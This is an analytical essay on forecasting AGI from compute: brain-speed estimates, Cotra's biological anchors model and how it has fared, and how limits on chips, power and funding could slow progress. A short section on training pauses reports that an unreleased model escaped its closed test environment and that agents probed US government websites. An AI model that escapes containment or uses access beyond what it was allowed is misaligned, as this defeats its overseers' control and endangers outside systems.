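Smith made no such calculation for AI. He went to Stanford in 1966 to study it, but told IEEE Spectrum that he returned to graphics because he was convinced AI would not advance much in his lifetime. He said this six years after AlexNet. In the 1960s, nobody could list the steps a thinking program would take, so nobody could count its operations the way Catmull could count frames.

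Many forecasters who wanted a date for AI used the human brain as a substitute for this missing number. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina. It detects edges and movement, as computer vision programs do, so he could estimate how many operations a computer would need to replace it. He then scaled the result up to the whole brain and got 10 trillion operations a second.

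Moravec predicted that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, quotes these dates in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021).

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to match that speed around 2020, and a computer to pass for a human in conversation by 2029.

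Joseph Carlsmith reviewed both kinds of method, and others, in a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 can do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, and one version was selling for $4,982 in 2026. The table shows how much it would cost to match each estimate of the brain's speed with this hardware.

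| Estimate of the brain's speed | Operations per second | Number of RTX 5090 cards | Cost of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, and the low end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ | one-tenth of a card | about $500 |
| Carlsmith, central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 10 | about $50,000 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 190 | about $950,000 |
| Carlsmith, high end of range | 10¹⁷ | 950 | about $4.8 million |

Moravec's hardware forecast was too cautious. Seven $500 gaming cards of the model used to train AlexNet in 2012 could in theory perform 10 trillion operations a second, for $3,500 instead of the $10 million he had predicted. Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic, because at the RTX 5090's launch price of about $2,000, a thousand dollars bought only about 1/400 of the speed he had expected by 2020, and using lower-precision arithmetic only partly closes that gap.

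By Carlsmith's central estimate, computing at the speed of a brain is now cheap. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and rented for an average of $2.74 an hour in October 2026, well below the American minimum wage. But renting one does not get anyone a human-level worker, so slow hardware can't have been the only obstacle.

Memory and training also matter. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, which is the memory of about 3,000 RTX 5090 cards at 32 gigabytes each. A single chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need more than 3,000 years to complete a leading model's training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

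If Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right, a human brain does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first twenty years, and training a leading AI model takes about 160 times as much computation. The model can supply far more facts than any twenty-year-old but still can't do everything a twenty-year-old can. Either current methods use computation less efficiently than the brain, or the brain does more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

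Carlsmith's range is also too wide to give a useful date. The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one, so if price-performance doubles every two and a half years, the computing power in the high estimate will take 33 years to become as cheap as that in the low estimate is today.

People still disagree about when Moravec expected AI to arrive. Yudkowsky presents him as having predicted it for around 2010. Christiano calls this uncharitable and reads the book as pointing to some time between 2010 and 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo found a passage that suggests machines will surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. Gwern Branwen adds that Moravec's later work treated cheap hardware as a precondition, after which researchers would still need time to develop the programs. On this reading, his hardware forecast came true early, but it is too early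 to judge his forecast about AI.

### How the biological anchors model works

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to turn this style of reasoning into a proper model in 2020. Her target was transformative AI, but most discussions of the model refer to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines AGI as AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. The model has four steps:

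1. Estimate how much training compute such a system would need with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better methods will reduce this requirement.
3. Estimate how much compute developers will be able to buy each year, from the price of computing and their willingness to spend.
4. For each year, find the probability that the affordable compute is at least as large as the requirement.

The first step is the most subjective, and it draws on biology. Cotra used several *anchors*, which are amounts of computation found in nature. One is the computation a human brain does while a person grows up. At the other extreme is the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution, which is more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that almost all of this computation comes from nematodes, a kind of tiny worm, because they vastly outnumber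 all other animals.

Cotra gave most weight to anchors between these extremes. They assume that developers train a neural network about as powerful as the brain by current methods, and the compute then depends on how long the network has to act before it can learn whether it did well:

training compute = FLOP/s of the network × seconds per training example × number of examples

Suppose the network runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹⁴ examples (round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). If it can learn something from every second of experience, as a model that predicts the next word roughly can, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. If each example is a plan that takes a week to play out, training takes 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If the plan takes a year, the total is 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, or 30 million times the first figure. Cotra called the time each example takes a horizon, which is different from METR's time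 horizon.

She combined the anchors into one probability distribution and allowed for some chance that no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 methods. According to Kokotajlo, she considered it about 50 percent likely that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which is about 12 orders of magnitude less.

If effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude. Cotra's median date was about 2053, or 33 years after 2020, which implies average growth of 2.3-fold a year. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extended version of the model in which AI systems speed up AI research, and its median was 2043. By then, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040.

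### Does biology show how much compute AI needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the first step. He argues that a brain shows how much computation one particular design takes, and a machine built differently might take far more or far less. He compares computation to power use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

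The evolution anchor illustrates his argument. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and most of its computation took place in worms. An AI developer chooses a goal, measures progress toward it and keeps what works, so the amount of computation in worms has no obvious connection to the amount the developer will need.

A more modest use of biology avoids part of this objection. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher who commented on the essay, considers the idea that the anchors give upper limits. On this view, developers will match nature's design when they have as much compute, or sooner if that design is wasteful. This assumes they can find designs at least as good as nature's, which nobody can guarantee. An upper limit also supports only the claim that AI will arrive by a certain date, so it can't produce a median.

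Kosoy mainly objects to stating the requirement in terms of 2020 methods, because old methods often cannot reach a modern result with any realistic amount of compute. She asks whether ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched a few patterns in what people typed, could compete with GPT-3 if run on a bigger computer.

Christiano's figures for chess show that the relative contributions of hardware and software depend on the level of play being considered. The program Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. A modern program could have won it with about 50 times less spending on compute, and Fritz could have won it on modern hardware with more than 1,000 times less. Hardware therefore contributed much more than software to reaching the 1995 level, but software contributed much more to reaching the level of 2015, because the old programs gained so little from extra compute. A forecaster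 in 1995 who calculated how much compute Fritz would need to play like a program of 2015 would have got an enormous number and predicted a date that was far too late.

Carl Shulman defends forecasting from compute on other grounds. He points out that the compute used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Compute has therefore changed more than any other input, so forecasters should model it most carefully. Kosoy replies that methods can improve quickly even if the number of researchers stays constant, because they still produce new ideas every year. Shulman's argument is a good reason to track compute closely, but it doesn't help estimate how much compute is required.

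The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the biology hardly mattered, because the model is mostly a restatement of the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper forever, someone will eventually be able to afford even a rerun of evolution. Alexander answered that the model is still useful because it calculates when each level of computing power becomes affordable. That is fair, but how useful the date is depends on whether the level is right.

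### How the model has done since 2020

The model's date is still in the future, so nobody can yet say how wrong it was. Alexander calls the forecast about twenty years too late based on what other forecasters now expect, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The model's growth rates can already be checked against several years of measurements.

Alexander relies on a review of Davidson's model that John Crox published in 2025 using Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, even though they made their forecasts before most of the recent boom in data centers. They didn't account for the fact that training runs were getting longer, which added somewhat to the compute used. They made their large error in forecasting algorithmic progress.

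| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander gives all of these figures except the forecast for training compute, which is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Effective compute grew three times as fast as forecast. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 and training compute for a factor of 1.3. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

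Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She also cited a test of commercial optimization software, in which the time needed to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months.

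She then lowered the rate because she thought such studies would overstate progress toward transformative AI. Many researchers compete directly to improve performance on a narrow test, but nobody could train a transformative system and measure the savings. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her adjustment gave growth of 30 percent a year, so the compute needed halves about every 32 months, twice as long as in her main source.

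Her caution explains a little under a third of the error. Without it, she would still have used 1.7-fold a year instead of 3-fold. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of an easy test, on which measured progress is slower.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, and the date depends heavily on it. In the next table, only this rate changes; the requirement stays at 10³⁵ FLOP and training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model fell between 2023 and 2025.

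| Source | Algorithmic progress per year | Year when effective compute reaches 10³⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's correction | 1.1-fold | 2040 |
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 2038 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 2035 |
| Epoch AI, as Alexander reports it | 3-fold | 2032 |
| MIRI, low estimate | 16-fold | 2027 |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60-fold | 2025 |

The date in the second row is 15 years earlier than Cotra's own median because the table assumes training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, while she expected growth in spending to slow. If her requirement is right, the last row can't describe the whole period since 2020, because AGI would already have arrived. MIRI's figures may well be correct for matching existing models but far too high for building better ones.

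Correcting the growth rates also doesn't test Cotra's biology-based estimate of how much computation AGI requires. A requirement of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the forecast growth of 3.6-fold a year gives almost the same date as a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP with growth of 10.7-fold. If AGI arrived in 2032, we could not tell from the date alone whether she had underestimated growth or overestimated the requirement by a factor of 300,000. We know from direct measurement that she underestimated growth, but she may also have overestimated the requirement.

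Alexander thinks the requirement has held up, since the anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. This is only an impression, and the requirement is the most important number in the model. Anyone can extend trends in spending and prices, but the anchors were meant to supply the number that those trends can't provide. A corrected model may give a plausible date because the requirement is roughly right, or because forecasters in 2026 find dates around 2030 plausible for other reasons.

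The individual anchors have held up less well than their average. Alexander considers a horizon of seconds ruled out, because AI systems that are not yet AGI already complete tasks that take people hours. He also finds a horizon of years unlikely, since people can split most long projects into shorter pieces. He argues that this hardly matters, because the high and low anchors cancel out and a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date by itself. That shows the result doesn't depend on the odder anchors, but not that the remaining one is correct.

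The forecast was also too confident, giving less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, had pointed out one cause by 2022. Cotra's model used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, when it should have used a range for each. Ranges would have raised the probability of early dates, and a formal analysis might have shown how much the forecast depended on the input she had studied least.

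Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He expected AI to arrive before the 2050s, which now looks more likely than it did in 2021. He reasoned partly that researchers would find a new approach that no trend in compute could predict. Alexander doesn't think they have, and sees the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a change in the speed of progress within the same approach. That may be too dismissive, since the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen more than twice as fast as the scores of models without reasoning were rising. But reasoning models are still transformers that improve steadily with compute, so they support Cotra's general picture at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

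### When the requirement is unknown

Pixar's forecast and Cotra's have the same structure:

years to wait = orders of magnitude still missing ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Pixar needed about ten times more computing power and expected a tenfold increase every five years. If its founders had misjudged the computation per frame by a factor of three, their forecast would have shifted by less than two and a half years. They could also reduce the computation needed by accepting simpler pictures. For example, *Toy Story* is about toys, and plastic is much easier to render convincingly than skin.

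Cotra had to bridge a gap of about 12 orders of magnitude, and the estimates from her biological anchors differed by more than 15. She couldn't scale up from a smaller version of AGI, as Pixar could from a one-minute shot, because none existed. Epoch AI later tried to avoid relying on biology by using scaling laws to put a limit on the compute that a transformative model would need. These laws have the advantage of coming from experiments on AI systems, but someone still has to decide how small a model's errors must be before it counts as transformative.

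When compute grows quickly, uncertainty about how much of it AGI requires creates less uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Suppose the requirement could be a thousand times higher or lower than the best guess, a range of six orders of magnitude. Effective compute would take more than 16 years to cross that range at the average growth implied by Cotra's median, but less than six years at 10.7-fold a year. Forecasters can therefore give a narrower range of dates than in 2020 even if they know no more about what AGI requires, but only for as long as the fast growth continues.

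## What happens to AI progress if the growth of compute slows?

If compute grew half as fast, the time horizons of AI systems would grow about half as fast, according to a 2025 model. A slowdown has to come eventually, because training compute is growing much faster than the supply of chips and the money to buy them. Its effect would depend largely on how much AI systems can speed up research on a fixed number of chips.

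### Limits on the chips

Chipmakers are taking longer to shrink their transistors. Hennessy (2026), in *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, notes that the industry followed a shared timetable for 25 years and dropped it about ten years ago because it had become too hard to meet. Circuits that store data on the chip have also shrunk more slowly than circuits that calculate. Specialized designs have made up for much of this. Google's TPU v7 does 50 times as many 16-bit operations a second as the TPU v2 of 2017. But Hennessy thinks designers have already made most of the easy gains.

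Using fewer bits per number will not help for much longer. Even if networks still worked at 1 bit, halving twice more from 4 bits would make chips only about four times as fast. That equals about three and a half years of progress at 49 percent a year. New number formats have taken three to four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI, so developers should have most of the benefit of Nvidia's 4-bit chips from 2024 by about 2028.

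Using numbers with fewer bits also saves energy, but moving data uses far more energy than arithmetic. In figures from 2016 that Hennessy reproduces, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 16-bit one takes 1.1. Fetching data from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. A chip therefore saves energy mainly by reusing data it has already fetched.

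### Power and memory

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Power capacity tripled each year while computing capacity grew about fourfold, so computing per watt improved by about a third a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement in efficiency would take eight years, until about 2034.

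A gigawatt can supply roughly a million American homes. If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling every year, by late 2029 it would need as much power as all of the country's roughly 130 million homes. OpenAI's forecast implies slower growth. The company expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year.

The combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips had been growing 4.1-fold a year, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The price rises of 2026 suggest that demand for memory has since outgrown what factories can produce. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about two years to upgrade a chip factory and four to five to build an advanced one. If memory factories take as long, upgrades begun in 2026 will be finished around 2028, and new factories in 2030 or 2031.

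A very large training run also has to move data between its chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that a three-month run on present technology can't efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because beyond that the chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. This limit is 200 times MIT FutureTech's figure for a current leading model. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach the limit in a little over three years, around 2029 or 2030.

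Developers could go further by training for longer, but this has a limit too. Training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. Beyond that length, a developer would get better results by starting later with improved chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

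### How long can the money last?

MIT FutureTech calculates that, if current growth continued, training a frontier model would cost more than world GDP by 2040. It estimates that a current run costs $105 million, which would have to grow about a million-fold to reach that level. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports, that would take 11 years, until about 2037. At that rate, a single run would cost 1 percent of today's world GDP by about 2033.

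The companies that build data centers already put nearly all the cash from their operations into capital spending. Combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70 percent a year since 2023, while their cash from operations has grown about 23 percent a year. Epoch AI projected that this spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, and Microsoft was on course to reach it in 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

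Both these companies and AI developers can still borrow. The main example in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) is Anthropic, whose suppliers and partners raised nearly $50 billion of debt for data centers and chips. Anthropic announced the project when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt for the chips, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on a large guaranteed portion that also has first claim on repayment.

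Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That seems right for the next year or two, but lenders are counting on Anthropic's future revenue. If revenue falls short of their expectations, they will probably charge more for the next round or refuse to lend.

Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Forecasts that far ahead deserve little weight, because the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July.

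Building times could slow growth even if investors stay willing. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long companies wait for compute at different levels of investment:

| Investment by one laboratory | What it has to do | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | about 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | about 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 |
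| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 |
| $300 billion | Have a new advanced chip factory built | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it, which also delays the evidence investors need before they pay for the next increase. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would postpone a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The length of the delay is uncertain, since xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. OpenAI's budget also showed no slowdown by 2026, when the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute, three times as much as the year before.

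### Training is outgrowing the supply of chips

Training compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year, while the computing capacity of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. These trends cannot both continue indefinitely, because a single training run's share of that capacity would double every year.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 8,000 H100s for a year at 40 percent of their rated speed. By the end of 2025, companies had bought chips equal to about 20 million H100s, and about 13 million of these were new, since the world's stock had tripled that year. The run would still take only about 1/1,700 of what the new chips could do in a year. If that share kept doubling, a single run would need every new chip in the world after 11 doublings, around 2037.

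Developers will run short of chips for training earlier, because they also need chips for experiments and customers. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that training compute could grow faster than a laboratory's total stock of chips for only another one or two years. After that, the stock has to grow faster for training compute to keep its pace, and it can grow faster than the world's supply only if the laboratory takes a larger share of the world's chips.

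OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, which would give them about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did too. If chips gave 49 percent more computing per dollar each year, quadrupling the industry's compute would require its spending to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world economy.

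Growth in new computing capacity has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If spending leveled off, progress wouldn't stop suddenly, because companies would keep adding better chips to those they already own.

### Pauses in training

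OpenAI also chose to stop training its most advanced models twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the first pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its closed test environment. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports the second, in late September. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

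A week-long pause has little effect on the trend, because training compute that grows fivefold a year rises only about 3 percent in a week. Even a rule that let a company train for only half of each year would halve its compute just once, a delay of about five months at that rate of growth. A lasting slowdown would need a limit that tightened over time or kept companies from buying more chips.

OpenAI expects to pause again, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower development. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

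### A model of a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay longer time horizons. Their model has two equations. The first is:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, and A is the quality of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is a function that turns effective compute into a time horizon, and the model does not assume its shape in advance. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

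yearly gain in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The positive numbers λ and β describe how much experiments help and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

If experimental compute (E) stays the same, the level of algorithms (A) keeps rising, but its growth rate falls. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. The growth rate of algorithms therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

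Now suppose that training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate. The two equations then combine into one:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

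Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.45, and they quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Ten times the training compute with the same algorithms therefore makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. If experimental compute also grows tenfold, algorithms improve and the time horizon becomes about 7.7 times longer. The next table applies these estimates to several growth rates. Its last column covers growth from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours to one of 2,000 hours, or a working year.

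| Growth of compute per year | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time of time horizons | Time from 12 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Trend in training compute | 5.8 months | 3.6 years |
| 4-fold | OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | 6.8 months | 4.2 years |
| 2.5-fold | Trend in new chip capacity | 10 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.49-fold | Better chips, constant spending | 24 months | 14.5 years |

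To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods hardly differ. They measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the others from benchmark scores. If the theoretical model is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

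A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well. After each model family and benchmark was given its own starting level, the slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, probably in part because the amount of training text did not grow with model size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

The test supports a steady relationship over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it covers just two families. It also tests only the first equation and does not show that algorithms would improve more slowly if researchers had less compute for experiments.

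Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in September 2025. In these plans, compute grows at about its usual rate until 2028 and then more slowly. The researchers project that AI systems would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. The systems would reach 80 percent success on such tasks seven years later than on the simple trend.

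The delay is longer at 80 percent because AI systems have further to go when the slowdown begins. Suppose growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone that was one year away at the old rate would then take three years, a delay of two years, while one that was three years away would take nine, a delay of six.

### Do the model's assumptions hold?

METR's later measurements cast doubt on the first assumption, that time horizons grow at a steady rate. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, they doubled about every 4.7 months instead of every seven. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours. At the faster rate, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon around August 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins. Even if Claude Opus 4.6's true value was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the date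 would be early 2028. The four-year delay at 50 percent success could therefore disappear, although AI systems could still be delayed in reaching tasks that take people a year. This calculation extends the trend beyond 16 hours, where METR's measurements were unreliable.

Faster growth in time horizons could mean that each increase in compute now brings larger gains than it used to, in which case the forecast delays are too long. But the Llama and Qwen models suggest that returns shrink slightly as models grow. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent success rose from two years to seven. The forecast is very sensitive to the shape of F.

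OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since the forecast. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Higher spending now brings milestones forward, but it only delays the slowdown, because it makes the next tenfold increase harder to afford.

Leaving researchers out of the second equation matters less. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of it where algorithmic progress depends on staff as well as compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent rather than 50 percent.

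### Could AI research make up for missing hardware?

The model assumes that there can be no *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems find better algorithms, these make the AI systems better researchers, and progress accelerates without more chips. A rough calculation of this scenario with the model's own numbers assumes that AI systems do all the research, that every doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and that the compute for experiments stays fixed. In the version of the model with staff, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by a factor of 2^0.67, or 1.6. But because ideas have become harder to find, research input would have to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.95), or 2.1, to keep the growth rate steady.

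Algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. For progress to accelerate, λ/β would have to be above about 1.5, and it is estimated at 0.95. That gap is not very large given how uncertain these numbers are. The calculation also counts only the number of AI researchers, so progress could accelerate if each one became more capable too.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic about acceleration in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, automated research in one field helps research in others, and economic growth pays for more research. With software research fully automated and 5 percent of the work in other sectors automated, their simulation reaches a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. This result relies on advances outside software and extra money as well as on software progress. It shows how AI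 could ease the limits on spending by making the economy grow faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes the same economic loop but stresses that a shortage of people, compute or data could break it.

How much slower compute growth would hold back AI progress depends largely on whether extra researchers can replace experiments, perhaps by choosing more carefully which ones to run. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study of this question by Whitfill and Wu, who used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and compute could replace each other. When they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, both were necessary. The second version seems more realistic for methods that only help large models, such as transformers, but the data can't settle the question.

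The time needed for each round of improvement also limits AI progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't become infinite within a finite time unless the time per round shrinks toward zero. If the first round takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If every round takes at least a month, only a finite number fit. That would rule out a singularity, but progress could still be faster than exponential. Frontier training runs take months and have been getting longer, although developers can improve some methods without a new full-scale run.

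Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. The strongest is METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's index had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month, but this doesn't measure what they discover. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that more agents bring more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

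None of this evidence comes from a laboratory whose compute had stopped growing. Anthropic's research sped up while its spending on compute was rising fourfold a year, so AI researchers may have been effective partly because they had more chips to run on and more experiments to learn from. A laboratory could test this by giving one team of AI researchers a fixed amount of compute for a year and comparing its progress with that of a team whose compute kept growing.
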